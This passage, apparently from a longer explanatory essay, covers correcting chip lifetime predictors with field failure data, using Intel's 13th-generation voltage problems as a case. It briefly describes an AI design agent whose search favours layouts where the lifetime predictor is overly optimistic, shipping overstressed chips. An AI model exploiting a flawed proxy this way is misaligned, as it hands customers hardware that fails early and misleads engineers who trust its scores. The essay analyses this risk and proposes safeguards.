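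The case is only partly an example of trading lifetime for speed. Intel said that its 12th generation was not at risk because it used lower voltages and turbo frequencies, and one of the four conditions let hot processors run faster. But in Intel's tests, performance with microcode 0x12B was within normal variation of that with 0x125, so the excess voltage removed by the later updates had not measurably increased speed. The comparison doesn't show how correcting the i9 algorithm affected performance, because both versions included that correction.

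Intel's experience supports only one part of the argument about design agents, that overstressed chips can reach customers. Nothing in Intel's accounts suggests that an optimiser had pushed a throughput score too far, and Intel gives no failure rate that could be used to estimate how common such problems are.

### Correcting the lifetime predictor

Field data comes too late to save the design that produced it, but engineers can use it to correct the predictor for the next one. Most chips in the record will still be working, so their final lifetimes are unknown. Leaving them out would make the design look much worse than it is. The usual solution is to choose the predictor's parameters to maximise

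$$\log \mathcal{L} = \sum_{\text{failed}} \log f(t_i \mid x_i, m_i) + \sum_{\text{working}} \log R(c_i \mid x_i, m_i).$$

For a chip that failed at age $t_i$, $f$ is the predicted probability density of failure at that age. For a chip still working at age $c_i$, $R$ is the predicted probability of surviving that long. Both depend on the design $x_i$ and the mission profile $m_i$.

Suppose the predictor estimated a design's mean lifetime at ten years, so engineers expected 15 of 10,000 chips to fail from wear within two years. If 570 fail instead, a mean lifetime of five years fits the data much better. The simplest correction is to halve the predicted lifetimes of similar designs.

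Halving every lifetime prediction would be a mistake if the chips had run hotter than planned. An extra 10 °C can halve a chip's lifetime, so the 570 failures could have occurred even if the formula was correct and only the assumed temperature was wrong. Engineers can check temperature records to find out. If heat was the cause, they should correct the mission profile instead, because halving the predictions would make the next chip needlessly slow for customers who keep theirs cool.

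Even a well-corrected predictor may be unreliable for an agent's designs. Data from a million chips of one model are precise but cover only one design, and a company may have records for only a few dozen designs. All of those designs passed sign-off, so the records include little about the kinds of layout that engineers used to reject. If most wires in the older chips carried less than 70% of the permitted current, their failures are weak evidence about a layout with ten thousand wires at the limit.

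Field data from older hardware can fail to predict wear in a new design, even when no agent was involved. Data from Intel's 12th-generation processors would not have revealed the problems in the 13th, because the 12th generation ran at lower voltages and turbo frequencies. An agent makes prediction harder because its search favours designs whose lifetime the predictor overestimates, and these are likely to be the designs least like any in the records.

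Engineers can reduce this risk by limiting the agent's designs to stresses that the field data covers, or by using a predictor that gives cautious estimates outside that range. If an unusual feature adds enough speed to be worth keeping, they can stress-test it on a small test chip before using it in a product.

They can also run a few hundred of the first finished chips at full load before selling many more. If customers keep their chips busy a quarter of the time, and wear builds up only during work, a year of constant running represents four years of normal use. If the chips' mean lifetime is five years in normal use, about 40% of the tested chips would fail within that year. Running at constant full load would not reveal damage that builds up while a chip is idle, so some of the chips should run customers' ordinary workloads instead.
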